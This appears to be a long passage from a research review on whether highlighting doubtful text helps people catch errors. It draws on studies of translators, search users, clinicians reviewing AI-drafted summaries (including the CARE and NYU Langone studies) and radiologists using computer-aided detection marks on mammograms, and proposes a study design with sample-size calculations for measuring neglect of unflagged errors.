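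The human-made highlights did little to change these opinions. Only one of the six translators who used them said that they made the work faster and easier. Translators with these highlights corrected three percentage points more of the planted errors than those with the automatic highlights. The Italian group that used them left six serious errors, the best result in the experiment, but the Dutch group left 32, the worst result in that language. A developer can't assume that bringing a scorer closer to human judgement will make reviewers faster or more satisfied.

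### Doubtful numbers in a chatbot's answers

Token-probability highlights had their clearest success in a consumer task. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose delivery vehicles using a search tool based on a language model. Each question named two cars, and the better one had more cargo space relative to its length.

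In their second experiment, 120 online workers answered three such questions with a tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a red highlight on every measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. A third group also saw green highlights on the other measurements.

All three groups did well on the first two questions. On the third, where the tool's first answer was often wrong, the results were very different:

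| | No highlights | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right car | 26% | 53% | 58% |
| Average number of queries | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Highlights helped because they prompted people to ask again. Among those who began the third question by asking for the full comparison, 15 of 31 people with highlights sent a meaningful follow-up query. Only two of 19 people without highlights did so on either the second or the third question. Still, about half of the people who could have seen a warning didn't follow it up. Guessing between the two cars would have been right half the time, so the highlights mainly stopped people from being misled.

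The researchers' task design made the highlights almost perfectly informative. They put the correct measurements into a hidden prompt for every query except the first one on the third question, so anyone who asked again received the correct numbers. The model therefore assigned high probability to the correct numbers it gave and usually low probability to the wrong ones.

This design shows that people can use a good warning when checking takes one more query, but it was built to avoid unflagged errors, so it can't show what happens to them. The warnings' sensitivity, s in the break-even formula, is close to 100%, so d_u hardly matters. The tests on medical text found much lower sensitivity for token probabilities. Also, a clinician who asks the same model again about a misread record may get the same wrong answer.

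### Rejecting bad advice and good advice

A highlight can also make people reject statements that are correct. Bo, Wan and Anderson (*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 2024) measured both effects in a preregistered experiment (one with an analysis plan published in advance) with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong.

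Participants saw one of four versions of the advice. The first was plain, the second ended with a reminder to verify it, and the third had highlights on tokens with a probability below about 0.6, in a stronger colour below about 0.37. The fourth gave the reasoning but left out the final answer. The results for the logic questions cover only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer:

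| | Plain advice | Reminder | Highlights | Answer left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected bad advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Followed good advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |

With highlights, people rejected bad advice significantly more often. They also used good advice less often, and this drop was nearly as large, though not statistically significant. If good and bad advice were equally common, the share of right decisions would rise only from 55% to 57%. Bo and colleagues likewise found no significant improvement in how well people distinguished good advice from bad.

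The reminder did better on that measure, even though it was the same on every answer and so couldn't show which advice was wrong. Some of the benefit of highlights may therefore come from making people more cautious in general. The highlights in this experiment could provide little beyond that, because a faulty argument can consist entirely of probable words. The reminder's advantage was modest and did not appear in the bean-counting task. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a fixed message after a while.

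Clinicians could make the same mistake with a false flag, like the one on the codeine allergy. But unlike the participants, they can check the record, so they should make this mistake less often unless they are too busy to look.

### Marking doubtful text or all text

The displays in these experiments differ in what a reader can conclude from a sentence without a warning. If software highlights only doubtful text, a sentence may be unhighlighted for at least three reasons: its score was excellent, it just missed the threshold for highlighting, or the software never scored it. Several programmers in the highlighting experiment assumed that unhighlighted text had an excellent score.

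If software colours all text on a scale from red to green, the reader can tell a borderline score from an excellent one. In the CARE visit note, a sentence just above the threshold would look plain if the software highlighted only text below the threshold. On the full scale it would be pale green, so a clinician with a few spare minutes would know where to look next.

The drawback of marking all text is that errors with high confidence scores turn green. The line about Lasix in the same note may be wrong, but it had a perfect score, so it would get the strongest possible endorsement. If only doubtful text were marked, the line would be left plain. In the worked example with a sensitivity of 70%, all 15 unflagged errors would be some shade of green.

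People tend to prefer designs that colour every phrase of an answer according to how well the source supports it. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) report two experiments with 104 IBM employees each. Participants saw a question, a source text and an answer containing errors, first without marks and then with various designs. The questions concerned Beyoncé's films in the first experiment, and a medical or a personnel matter in the second. Colouring every phrase was the favourite design in both experiments. In the second, participants significantly preferred it to all the others, including one that coloured only the poorly supported phrases.

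Smaller units were less successful. In the second experiment, participants rated an answer with individually coloured words as harder to check than plain text. Do and colleagues suggest that the number of marks overwhelmed them. The researchers set the scores by hand in the first experiment and by comparison with a correct answer in the second, so the colours were far more reliable than a real scorer's. Participants also never had to find an error in either experiment.

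*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with full colouring. Twenty-six creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI tool that quoted research documents. In one condition, the software underlined each quote in green, yellow or red, depending on how closely it matched the source. Participants hovered over citations about 21 times per session in this condition and three times in the other. They hovered more often over doubtful quotes, 3.2 times per yellow or red underline compared with 0.9 times per green one.

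The warnings were very precise, since 79 of the 84 yellow and red quotes were wrong. Xu and colleagues didn't review the other 1,256 quotes, so the number of errors among the green quotes is unknown. A green underline showed only that the words appeared in the source, and an exact quote can still mislead out of context. Only the coloured quotes were clickable, which may account for some of the extra activity. Participants didn't open significantly more source documents overall, although they made more short visits.

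Only Spatharioti and colleagues compared the two designs on a task with right and wrong answers. People took longer on the two easy questions with the two-colour display than with plain text, but there was no clear sign that red alone slowed them down. The gap between 53% and 58% is about two people in groups of roughly 40, and the tool rarely marked errors in green. These experiments therefore don't show which design leads readers to miss more of the errors the tool is confident about.

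### Why preference, trust and detection disagree

The results on trust seem to conflict. Do and colleagues found that colours raised trust, even though about half of the answer in their first experiment was wrong. Xu and colleagues also found higher trust with coloured underlines. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger preregistered experiment, with 4,927 US adults, in which highlights lowered trust in AI search results and willingness to share them.

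The results differ partly because the studies asked different questions. Do and colleagues asked how much people trusted the AI system. Most of their participants had already noticed that the answer was inaccurate, and they trusted the system more once its colours matched the errors they had seen. The minority who had thought the answer was accurate trusted the system less after seeing the colours. Li and Aral asked about the response itself, which covered topics such as inflation and vaccines. Their participants had no source text to check the highlighted passages against, so the highlights mainly gave them a reason for doubt.

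In Li and Aral's experiment, some results had only orange highlights, for low confidence, and others had both orange and green, for high confidence. Trust fell in both cases, and fell further with orange alone. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but nobody saw green alone, so the orange highlights could account for the whole drop.

Lower trust does not necessarily lead to more checking. In this experiment, participants who saw highlights clicked less and spent less time on the search results than those who saw the same AI answers without highlights. They may have dismissed the answers instead of examining them. By contrast, Xu and colleagues observed higher trust and more checking. Clinicians can rarely dismiss the draft, since somebody still has to write the summary.

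People also can't easily judge whether highlights help them find errors. A translator notices the time spent on each false alarm, but can't know which errors they would have missed without the highlights. Each translator used only one display in the main task, so none could compare their own error counts across displays. The car buyers had the same problem. Highlights doubled their accuracy on the hard question, but they rated the tool's reliability and the search experience, if anything, slightly lower with highlights. In the same researchers' first experiment, people gave the AI tool the same reliability rating as an ordinary search engine, although about half of them had just chosen the wrong car with the AI tool's help.

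On logic questions with highlights, participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment became more confident after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. They also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring than the plain version, even though the highlights helped them reject bad advice.

Trust can even rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Li and Aral found that adding references to an AI answer increased trust by about the same amount whether the links were valid or broken. Clinical products that show evidence beside each sentence could have the same effect on clinicians who see a link but don't open it. A hospital that chooses a display by asking clinicians which one they trust or prefer could therefore pick the one where they miss more errors.

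## Studies of clinicians reviewing AI-written text, with and without flags

Doctors, too, can trust a draft and miss its errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer 18 patient messages, starting from AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained *seeded errors*, which researchers plant to test whether reviewers find them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the doctors missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts on average. Yet 90% of the doctors agreed the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed they were safe to use.

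### What clinicians find without flags

The doctors had no flags, so the share of errors they found, about a third, is an estimate of d_0, the share that reviewers find unaided. Each of the four flawed drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Fox and colleagues add that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, whereas the AI judges they tested did much worse on omissions.

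The researchers counted an error as found only if the doctor removed it before "sending" the reply. An error that a doctor noticed but left in would count as missed, so the share of errors noticed may be somewhat higher. If d_0 is about a third, flags-only review in the earlier worked example would need a sensitivity of only 37% to match a full read, instead of 56%.

Radiologists did far better in a proofreading test. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study in which Gertz and colleagues added errors to 200 radiology reports, including omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, other radiologists and trainees found 80.0%, and GPT-4 found 82.7%. The fastest human reader took 25 seconds per report.

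Some of these errors can be spotted from the text alone, such as a misspelling or a wrong side that contradicts another sentence in the same report. A wrong dose of apixaban looks normal until someone checks the record. The tasks also differed, since the radiologists were looking for errors and the primary care doctors were replying to patients. A ward doctor signing summaries at the end of a shift is probably closer to the primary care doctors in both respects.

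### Hospital courses at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The pilot covered 100 general medicine admissions of four to eight days. Each admission had two versions of the hospital course, the narrative part of the discharge summary that a ward doctor signs. The patient's own clinicians wrote one, and an AI tool built into the hospital's record system wrote the other.

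Ten residents (doctors in specialist training) edited both versions without knowing which was which. They had 10 minutes to read the patient's record and 3 minutes to edit each version. Eight senior hospital physicians then compared the edited pairs. Two of them judged each pair, for 200 comparisons in all.

Residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text. The senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete. But when they compared the versions for false statements, they preferred the edited clinician version in 52 comparisons (slightly in 43 of these) and the edited AI version in 19, and saw no difference in the other 129. Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now.

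The pilot can't supply a value for d_0, because the senior physicians rated the texts only after editing. The AI versions may have contained more errors before editing. The tool used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which could take in only a little text at once. The tool therefore had to work from summaries of summaries, which often scrambled the order of events. Newer models don't need this workaround. The clinicians who wrote the other versions had also treated the patients.

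The lower editing rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Small and colleagues interpret it as a sign of better drafts, and the completeness ratings support this. But residents who trusted fluent text would also have changed less of it, and they list automation bias among the possible reasons for the extra errors. In a commentary on the pilot, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) suggest another reason, that 10 minutes with an unfamiliar patient's record may be too short to detect subtle errors.

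NYU Langone now links every fact in an AI summary to the original note instead of using flags, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The hospital system also planned a randomised trial that would turn the tool on for only some clinicians, then compare the quality of the two groups' notes and the time spent on them. Such a trial could show whether the drafts help, but it would not test highlighting.

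### Wrong diagnostic suggestions

A trial of AI-assisted diagnosis, a different task from checking a summary, shows how strongly wrong AI text can influence a trained reader. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the randomised trial, which involved 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

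Physicians who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong suggestion, because the second group saw correct suggestions in half of its cases. If it did as well as the first group on those cases, its top choice was right only about 62% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

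The course didn't remove the effect, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced it. The trial also measured only one of the two concerns about highlighting, how readily physicians accept a wrong statement. The other is that marks elsewhere in a text could make a wrong statement easier to accept, and none of these studies included marks.

### The CARE experiment

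Bedi and colleagues appear to have run the only published experiment in which clinicians reviewed AI summaries with and without flags on doubtful sentences. In one of the closest alternatives, by Lin and colleagues, clinicians judged whether flagged omissions were real but didn't use the flags to review a summary. Another, *RadCLARE*, describes software that detected 437 of 506 errors in 1,000 Chinese radiology reports, and its developers compared error rates before and after introducing it. But the software was built for radiology reports, and total error rates don't separate flagged errors from unflagged ones.

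Three clinicians who co-wrote the CARE paper each reviewed 25 documents, for 75 reviews in total. The documents were visit notes and accounts of hospital stays, randomly assigned to come with flags (37 reviews) or without (38). Red flags marked summary sentences that might be unsupported, and blue flags marked source sentences that the summary might have wrongly left out. In each review, the clinician read the source and the summary, highlighted important missing content, and edited the summary.

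The summarizer had made the errors itself; they were not deliberately seeded. GPT-5's labels served as the answer key. The flags came from an earlier version of CARE, so the 83% to 95% sensitivity that the current version reached in offline tests doesn't apply here.

| | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician or flagged by CARE | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions highlighted by the clinician | 50.4% | 60.3% |
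| Omissions flagged by CARE | – | 56.7% |
| Omissions without a flag that the clinician highlighted | – | 22.3% |
| Hallucinated sentences removed or rewritten | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

*All omission figures are shares of the omissions that GPT-5 labelled, averaged over reviews.*

The paper's main result is the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the higher figure includes every correctly flagged omission, whether or not the clinician paid attention to the flag. If clinicians had ignored the flags and still found 50.4% of the omissions, and these had overlapped only by chance with the 56.7% that CARE flagged, the two sets together would have covered 78.5%, close to the observed 79.0%. The result shows that the flags were reasonably sensitive, but it doesn't show that they changed how clinicians worked.

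The share of errors that the clinicians found themselves is more informative. It rose from 50.4% without flags to 60.3% with them (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than a two-sided test). One clinician went from 70% to 71%, another from 63% to 76%, and the third from 20% to 33%. The differences between clinicians were much larger than the apparent effect of the flags.

Part of the gain may also come from which documents received flags. Clinicians highlighted about 33 sentences per review both with and without flags, and GPT-5 labeled about 15% of these as true omissions, or roughly five per review in each condition. If clinicians found the same number of omissions but a higher percentage of the total, the documents with flags probably had fewer omissions to find.

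There is also no evidence that flags improved the final summaries. When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, the omission rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points both with and without flags. Clinicians who highlight a missing fact don't necessarily add it to the summary.

### Did the clinicians neglect unflagged omissions?

The detection rates that matter for neglect, d_u for unflagged omissions and d_f for flagged ones, can be estimated from the published figures. CARE flagged 56.7% of the omissions and left 43.3% unflagged. The clinicians found 60.3% of all omissions. The unflagged omissions they found made up 22.3% of all omissions, and the flagged ones made up the remaining 38.0% (60.3 − 22.3). d_u is therefore about 52% (22.3/43.3), and d_f is about 67% (38.0/56.7).

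A d_u of 52% is nearly the same as the 50.4% that clinicians found without flags. The break-even value at these rates would be about 29%. These results suggest that the flags did not lead clinicians to neglect the omissions that CARE had missed.

But the comparison is only approximate, because the omissions CARE failed to flag may have been easier or harder than average for people to find. If clinicians without flags would have found 65% of those omissions, then 52% would be a substantial drop. The task also made clinicians less likely to overlook unflagged omissions, because it explicitly required them to search the source for missing content and gave them more than 11 minutes per document on average. They read the documents in full, with flags, and knew what the experiment was for.

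Clinicians also left about a third of the correctly flagged omissions unhighlighted. They may have disagreed with GPT-5 about what was important, or seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already blue. Bedi and colleagues didn't log whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag, so it's hard to tell these explanations apart. If the second explanation is right, the true d_f would be higher than 67%.

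### Edits to hallucinated sentences

Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of hallucinated sentences when they had flags and 47% when they didn't. If the flags had caused this gain by directing attention, it should have appeared in the flagged sentences. But clinicians edited 51% of the flagged hallucinations and 58% of the unflagged ones, so Bedi and colleagues don't attribute the gain to the flags.

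Clinicians with flags edited unflagged hallucinations more often than clinicians without flags edited hallucinations in general, which is the opposite of neglect. Clinicians with flags changed more than half of the wrong sentences in unmarked text, so the most extreme form of neglect, in which they stop reading that text, is unlikely under these conditions.

It provides much weaker evidence about a moderate drop, partly because there were few hallucinations. At the error rates in the CARE tests, a visit note or hospital-stay summary contains about one hallucinated sentence, so each condition had around 40. With numbers that small, a gap of nine percentage points could easily arise by chance.

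The flagged hallucinations were rarer still. If all three percentages come from the same pool of sentences, an overall rate of 56% means that only about 29% of the hallucinations carried a flag:

51x + 58(1 − x) = 56, so x ≈ 0.29

That is about 12 sentences. One more edit would have raised 51% to about 59% and removed the gap between flagged and unflagged text. Rounding adds to the uncertainty, because the unrounded figures could put the flagged share anywhere from about 15% to 45%.

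Clinicians may also edit a false sentence without noticing that it is false. One of the three rewrote most summaries from scratch and said that they relied less on the flags as a result. Rewriting a whole summary will change most of its false sentences, whether or not the clinician spots them. The edit rate for correct sentences would help show how much of the editing reflects detection. If clinicians also changed half of those, the figures of 51% and 58% would mostly reflect their writing habits.

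After each of their two sessions, the clinicians rated the helpfulness of the hallucination flags on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.7. As with the translators and car buyers, this rating doesn't measure whether the flags helped them find errors.

### A design that would separate flags from errors

In the CARE experiment, the software decided which errors got flags. To measure neglect, researchers need to make that decision by lot, so that the same error carries a flag for some readers and none for others. A third group has to see the same document with no flags. With the wrong apixaban dose from the invented discharge summary, the design would look like this:

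| Readers | Apixaban sentence | Other sentences | Rate measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Flagged | Some flagged | d_f |
| Group B | Not flagged | Some flagged | d_u |
| Group C | Not flagged | None flagged | d_0 |

The difference between groups C and B measures neglect, because both groups read the same wrong sentence unmarked, but only group B sees highlighting elsewhere on the page. Rotating the groups between documents would let every clinician work under all three conditions, which would keep easy errors and careful readers from being concentrated in one condition.

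Most of the flags in groups A and B should fall on correct sentences, because that is where most flags fell in CARE's offline tests on clinical text. If every flag marked an error, the study would measure how clinicians respond to a system that hospitals can't buy.

Many documents should contain no seeded error, but even notes written by clinicians can't be assumed to be error-free. Fox and colleagues had AI models audit 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections against the transcripts. The models found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Many of these were omissions, which a clinician might reasonably have made on purpose. Still, researchers who treated such notes as error-free would count some of the real errors that reviewers found as false alarms.

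Seeding an omission is also difficult because notes often repeat facts. About a third of the facts that Fox and colleagues mapped appeared in more than one place, so a reviewer who doesn't report a missing allergy may have seen it elsewhere in the note. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 of 126 attempts passed a check that the fact was gone and the note still read naturally.

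The seeded errors should resemble those that products make. Fox and colleagues' audit of commercial scribes found errors concentrated in allergies and medication, invented patient identity, and physical examinations recorded in notes of telephone calls. Researchers could also collect real errors from AI drafts, since planted ones may be unusually easy for software to flag, as in the translation experiment. The best errors for group B are ones that an actual scorer missed, because clinicians would see those without a flag.

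Each error also needs a severity grade, so that researchers can tell whether clinicians find the dangerous ones. Grading requires written criteria. When two AI models graded the same details for Fox and colleagues without such criteria, their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two other models that used a written rubric reached 0.66.

The design should also include time pressure, because clinicians are most tempted to skip unmarked text when they don't have time to read it. The three-minute editing limit at NYU Langone is one model, although Small and colleagues concede that it may have been too short and inflated the number of errors. Testing both a short and a longer limit would show whether clinicians skip unmarked text only under pressure, but it would double the number of conditions.

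### How many error readings it takes

An *error reading* is one clinician reviewing one document that contains one error. The standard formula for comparing two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, gives the number of readings needed in each condition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For a fall from 50% to 40%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 385 readings. Smaller falls take many more, and larger ones far fewer:

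| Detection of unflagged errors falls from 50% to | Readings per condition |
|---|---|
| 45% | about 1,560 |
| 40% | 385 |
| 23% | 46 |
| 10% | 17 |

In the worked example with a flag sensitivity of 40%, flags did harm once d_u fell below 23%, and a fairly small experiment could detect a drop of that size (last two rows). With omissions included, the break-even point was about 46%, so the drop in the first row, which is hard to detect, could be enough for flags to do harm.

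These numbers are correct only if the readings are independent, and they aren't when one clinician supplies many of them. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of readings per clinician and ρ measures how much clinicians differ from each other. With 20 readings each and a ρ of 0.1, the 385 readings become about 1,120. In the CARE experiment, the unaided clinicians found between 20% and 70% of the omissions, so ρ could well be higher.

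Having each clinician work under all three conditions avoids most of this penalty, because each clinician is compared with themselves. But habits may carry over between conditions. A clinician who has learned to rely on flags may read less carefully when the next document has none, which would lower d_0 and hide some of the neglect.

These studies need a variety of errors as well as enough readers. The 20 doctors in the study of patient messages produced 80 readings of drafts containing errors, but there were only four such drafts. If those four errors happened to be unusually hard to notice, adding more doctors wouldn't have corrected the result.

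### Error rates and awareness of the test

Researchers usually seed many errors because clinicians' time is expensive. Errors appeared in 22% of the patient-message drafts and in half of the treatment group's cases in the diagnostic trial. Whether such rates are realistic depends on the kind of error. The audit of commercial scribes found at least one error in 31% of notes, so 22% isn't excessive if errors of every kind are counted. Hallucinations can be much rarer. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* reports that in the Stanford pilot of hospital-course drafts, only two of 100 summaries had hallucinations and 25 had omissions.

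High seeding rates keep readers alert, which makes neglect of unmarked text look smaller than it would be on a ward. But they also raise flag precision, so participants have more reason to trust the flags and may neglect unmarked text more than clinicians who see mostly false alarms.

Tests on unselected documents avoid the second distortion. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) ran error detectors on 1,000 consecutive radiology reports. Errors were rare, which limited precision. Adding one step to extract the relevant text and another to reject false positives cut the number of reports needing human review from 192 to 88 and more than doubled precision. Most of this benefit could have gone undetected in a test with errors in half the reports.

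However, a low error rate means that more reviews are needed. If one document in ten contains an error, 385 error readings require 3,850 reviews per condition, or 11,550 for all three. These would take more than 2,100 hours at 11 minutes each, as in the CARE experiment, or about 580 hours with a three-minute limit. With 200 clinicians, each would review about 58 documents. Such a study is feasible but would be much larger than any done so far.

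A cheaper study design is to let clinicians get used to sound documents before the first error appears. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. In a study of summaries, the most realistic measurement is probably whether a clinician catches the first error after a long run of sound drafts, because a clinician who has caught one error will be on the lookout for more.

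It is harder to keep clinicians from knowing that they are being tested. They have to consent to an experiment, and most will suspect planted errors if they know that it concerns errors. If an ethics committee agrees, researchers can describe it as a study of review time and explain the rest afterwards. Extra vigilance would raise both d_0 and d_u, but probably not equally. It would have the most effect on text that clinicians would otherwise skip, so the study would underestimate neglect.

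Other features of a simulation lower detection rates. No patient will be harmed, and the reader has never met the person in the record. The difference between conditions is therefore likely to carry over to practice better than any single detection rate.

A hospital could avoid both planted errors and artificial conditions by withholding flags at random in routine use and having independent reviewers audit the signed summaries. Planting an error in a real patient's record would be dangerous if the software failed to remove it before the summary was sent. But if only two summaries in 100 contain a hallucination, reviewers would have to audit more than 19,000 summaries per condition to find 385 that do. Counting omissions too would reduce this to between 1,400 and 1,600, as long as the reviewers could agree on which facts should have been included.

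## Computer marks on mammograms and the cancers left unmarked

A study of three clinicians reviewing 75 documents can't show how people treat flags after years of daily use. Breast screening has a much longer record of using software flags. In 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Researchers have studied CAD in the laboratory, where they knew which cancers had no mark, and in routine screening of hundreds of thousands of women.

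Under the instructions, the reader examined the mammogram in the usual way before looking at the marks, and then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. The marks were meant to point out spots the reader might have overlooked, not to help judge whether a spot the reader had already noticed was cancer. The equivalent for summaries is for the clinician to read the whole summary and then check the flagged passages.

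Nearly all the marks made by ImageChecker, an early computer-aided detection product, were false alarms. It marked about 90% of cancers but put an average of 2.06 marks on each case, according to an evaluation cited in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004). Among 1,000 US screening mammograms, five or six belong to women with cancer. Even if the software marked each cancer twice, once in each view of the breast, only about one mark in 200 would fall on a cancer. By comparison, CARE's flags on AI summaries were right 22% to 49% of the time.

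### Cancers without a mark

Alberdi and colleagues gave 20 British film readers the mammograms of 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, together with ImageChecker's marks. They chose the cases so that ImageChecker had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. In an earlier trial with the same readers, the software had missed only about 30% of cancers.

The readers found so few of the cancers that the researchers wondered whether the films were too difficult. To check, they showed the same films without marks to 19 other readers.

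| Cancers in the test | Number | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No marks on the mammogram | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Experienced readers who looked again, knowing where the cancers were, judged that six were probably invisible. Leaving these out narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Readers then recalled 61% of the cancers when the computer's marks were shown and 73% when they weren't. For cancers on mammograms where the computer had placed no marks, the figures were 33% and 54%.

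The two groups of readers may not be comparable, because correct marks should have helped, yet readers with marks did nine percentage points worse in the first row of the table. That difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. Readers with marks also recalled slightly fewer healthy women (10% compared with 14%), so they may have been less inclined to recall anyone. If that accounts for nine points in every row, the remaining loss is about four points where the marks were in the wrong place and 16 where there were none. On this estimate, the loss was greatest on mammograms with no marks, and clinicians might likewise be most likely to miss errors in summaries with no flags.

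A loss like this is easy to overlook when CAD misses few cancers. Across the 20 cancers that CAD missed, readers recalled about 39% with CAD and 57% without it. If CAD had missed only one cancer in ten, the same 18-point drop on the missed cancers would have lowered overall detection by less than two points.

Readers also had trouble noticing that the software had become less sensitive. Ten of the 20 filled in a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found the marks more useful than before because they had seen fewer distracting ones. A hospital that asked clinicians about a new flagging system could get similarly favourable answers even after a change that left more errors unflagged.

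Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations for the missed cancers. Readers may have searched less carefully when there were no marks, or they may have seen something doubtful and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless. Reading the film before checking the marks protects against careless searching, but a reader can still drop a suspicion after finding that the area is unmarked.

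### Readers who gained and readers who lost

The earlier trial had a stronger design. Fifty readers each examined the mammograms of 180 women, 60 of whom had cancer, once with marks and once without, in random order. In the original analysis, the marks had no significant effect on how many women with cancer or how many healthy women the readers recalled.

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data and found that this average combined effects in opposite directions. They ranked readers by how well they told cancers from healthy breasts when reading without marks, and cancers by how many readers missed them in those readings. With marks, the 44 less accurate readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), which is about 32 more correct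 decisions in nearly 2,000 readings. The six most accurate readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7), which is about 13 fewer correct decisions in about 90 readings.

The software had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones. It therefore helped least with the cancers for which readers most needed help, an overlap between human and machine failures that Strigini and colleagues had warned about. The best readers working alone recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with the 27% the software marked, so they had more to lose by relying on it.

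The result for the six readers is fragile. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing where the effects were, and they identified the best readers by their performance without marks. Some of those six may have done unusually well in that session and would have done worse in the other one regardless of the marks. Povyakalo and colleagues consider this unlikely, because readers' accuracy scores were not significantly related to the share of cancers they recalled. But the p-value for that relationship was 0.08, which isn't much reassurance with so small a group.

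Some laboratory results are more favourable to marks. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 from women whose cancer had appeared after a negative screening. With CAD they identified cancer in 42.1% of the readings where it was present, up from 32.2% without it, although the software had marked only 16 of the 31 cancers. They also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more women overall. Part of the gain may have come from being more willing to recall women. In *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers detect) rose by about three percentage points with CAD for both breast specialists and trainees.

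These results are compatible with readers missing more of the unmarked cancers when they use CAD. *The message matters* reports that, in experiments, a correct mark reduces misses, while a misplaced or absent mark leads to more misses than having no CAD. The overall effect on misses depends on how often the software is right.

### Marks in routine screening

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US network of mammography registries, links screening results to later cancer diagnoses. Its data allow two large comparisons. The first covers 222,135 women screened between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities, seven of which introduced computer-aided detection (CAD) during that time. The second covers 323,973 women screened with digital mammography between 2003 and 2009, when most radiologists in the network were already using CAD.

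| | Seven facilities before CAD | Same facilities after CAD | 2003–2009, without CAD | 2003–2009, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 84,900 | 31,186 | 129,807 | 495,818 |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Recall rate | 10.1% | 13.2% | 9.1% | 8.7% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |

*Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall.*

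When the seven facilities introduced CAD, radiologists recalled about 31 more women per 1,000 mammograms and the biopsy rate rose by a fifth. The number of cancers detected hardly changed. Sensitivity appeared to rise, but only 156 women screened with CAD had cancer, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

The increase in recalls was smaller in later data. NEJM Clinician describes an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, in which the recall rate at facilities that adopted CAD rose only from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change. Data from 2003–2009 showed no sign of additional recalls and no benefit. Radiologists may have learned to dismiss most of the marks, which would remove both the false alarms and any gain in detection.

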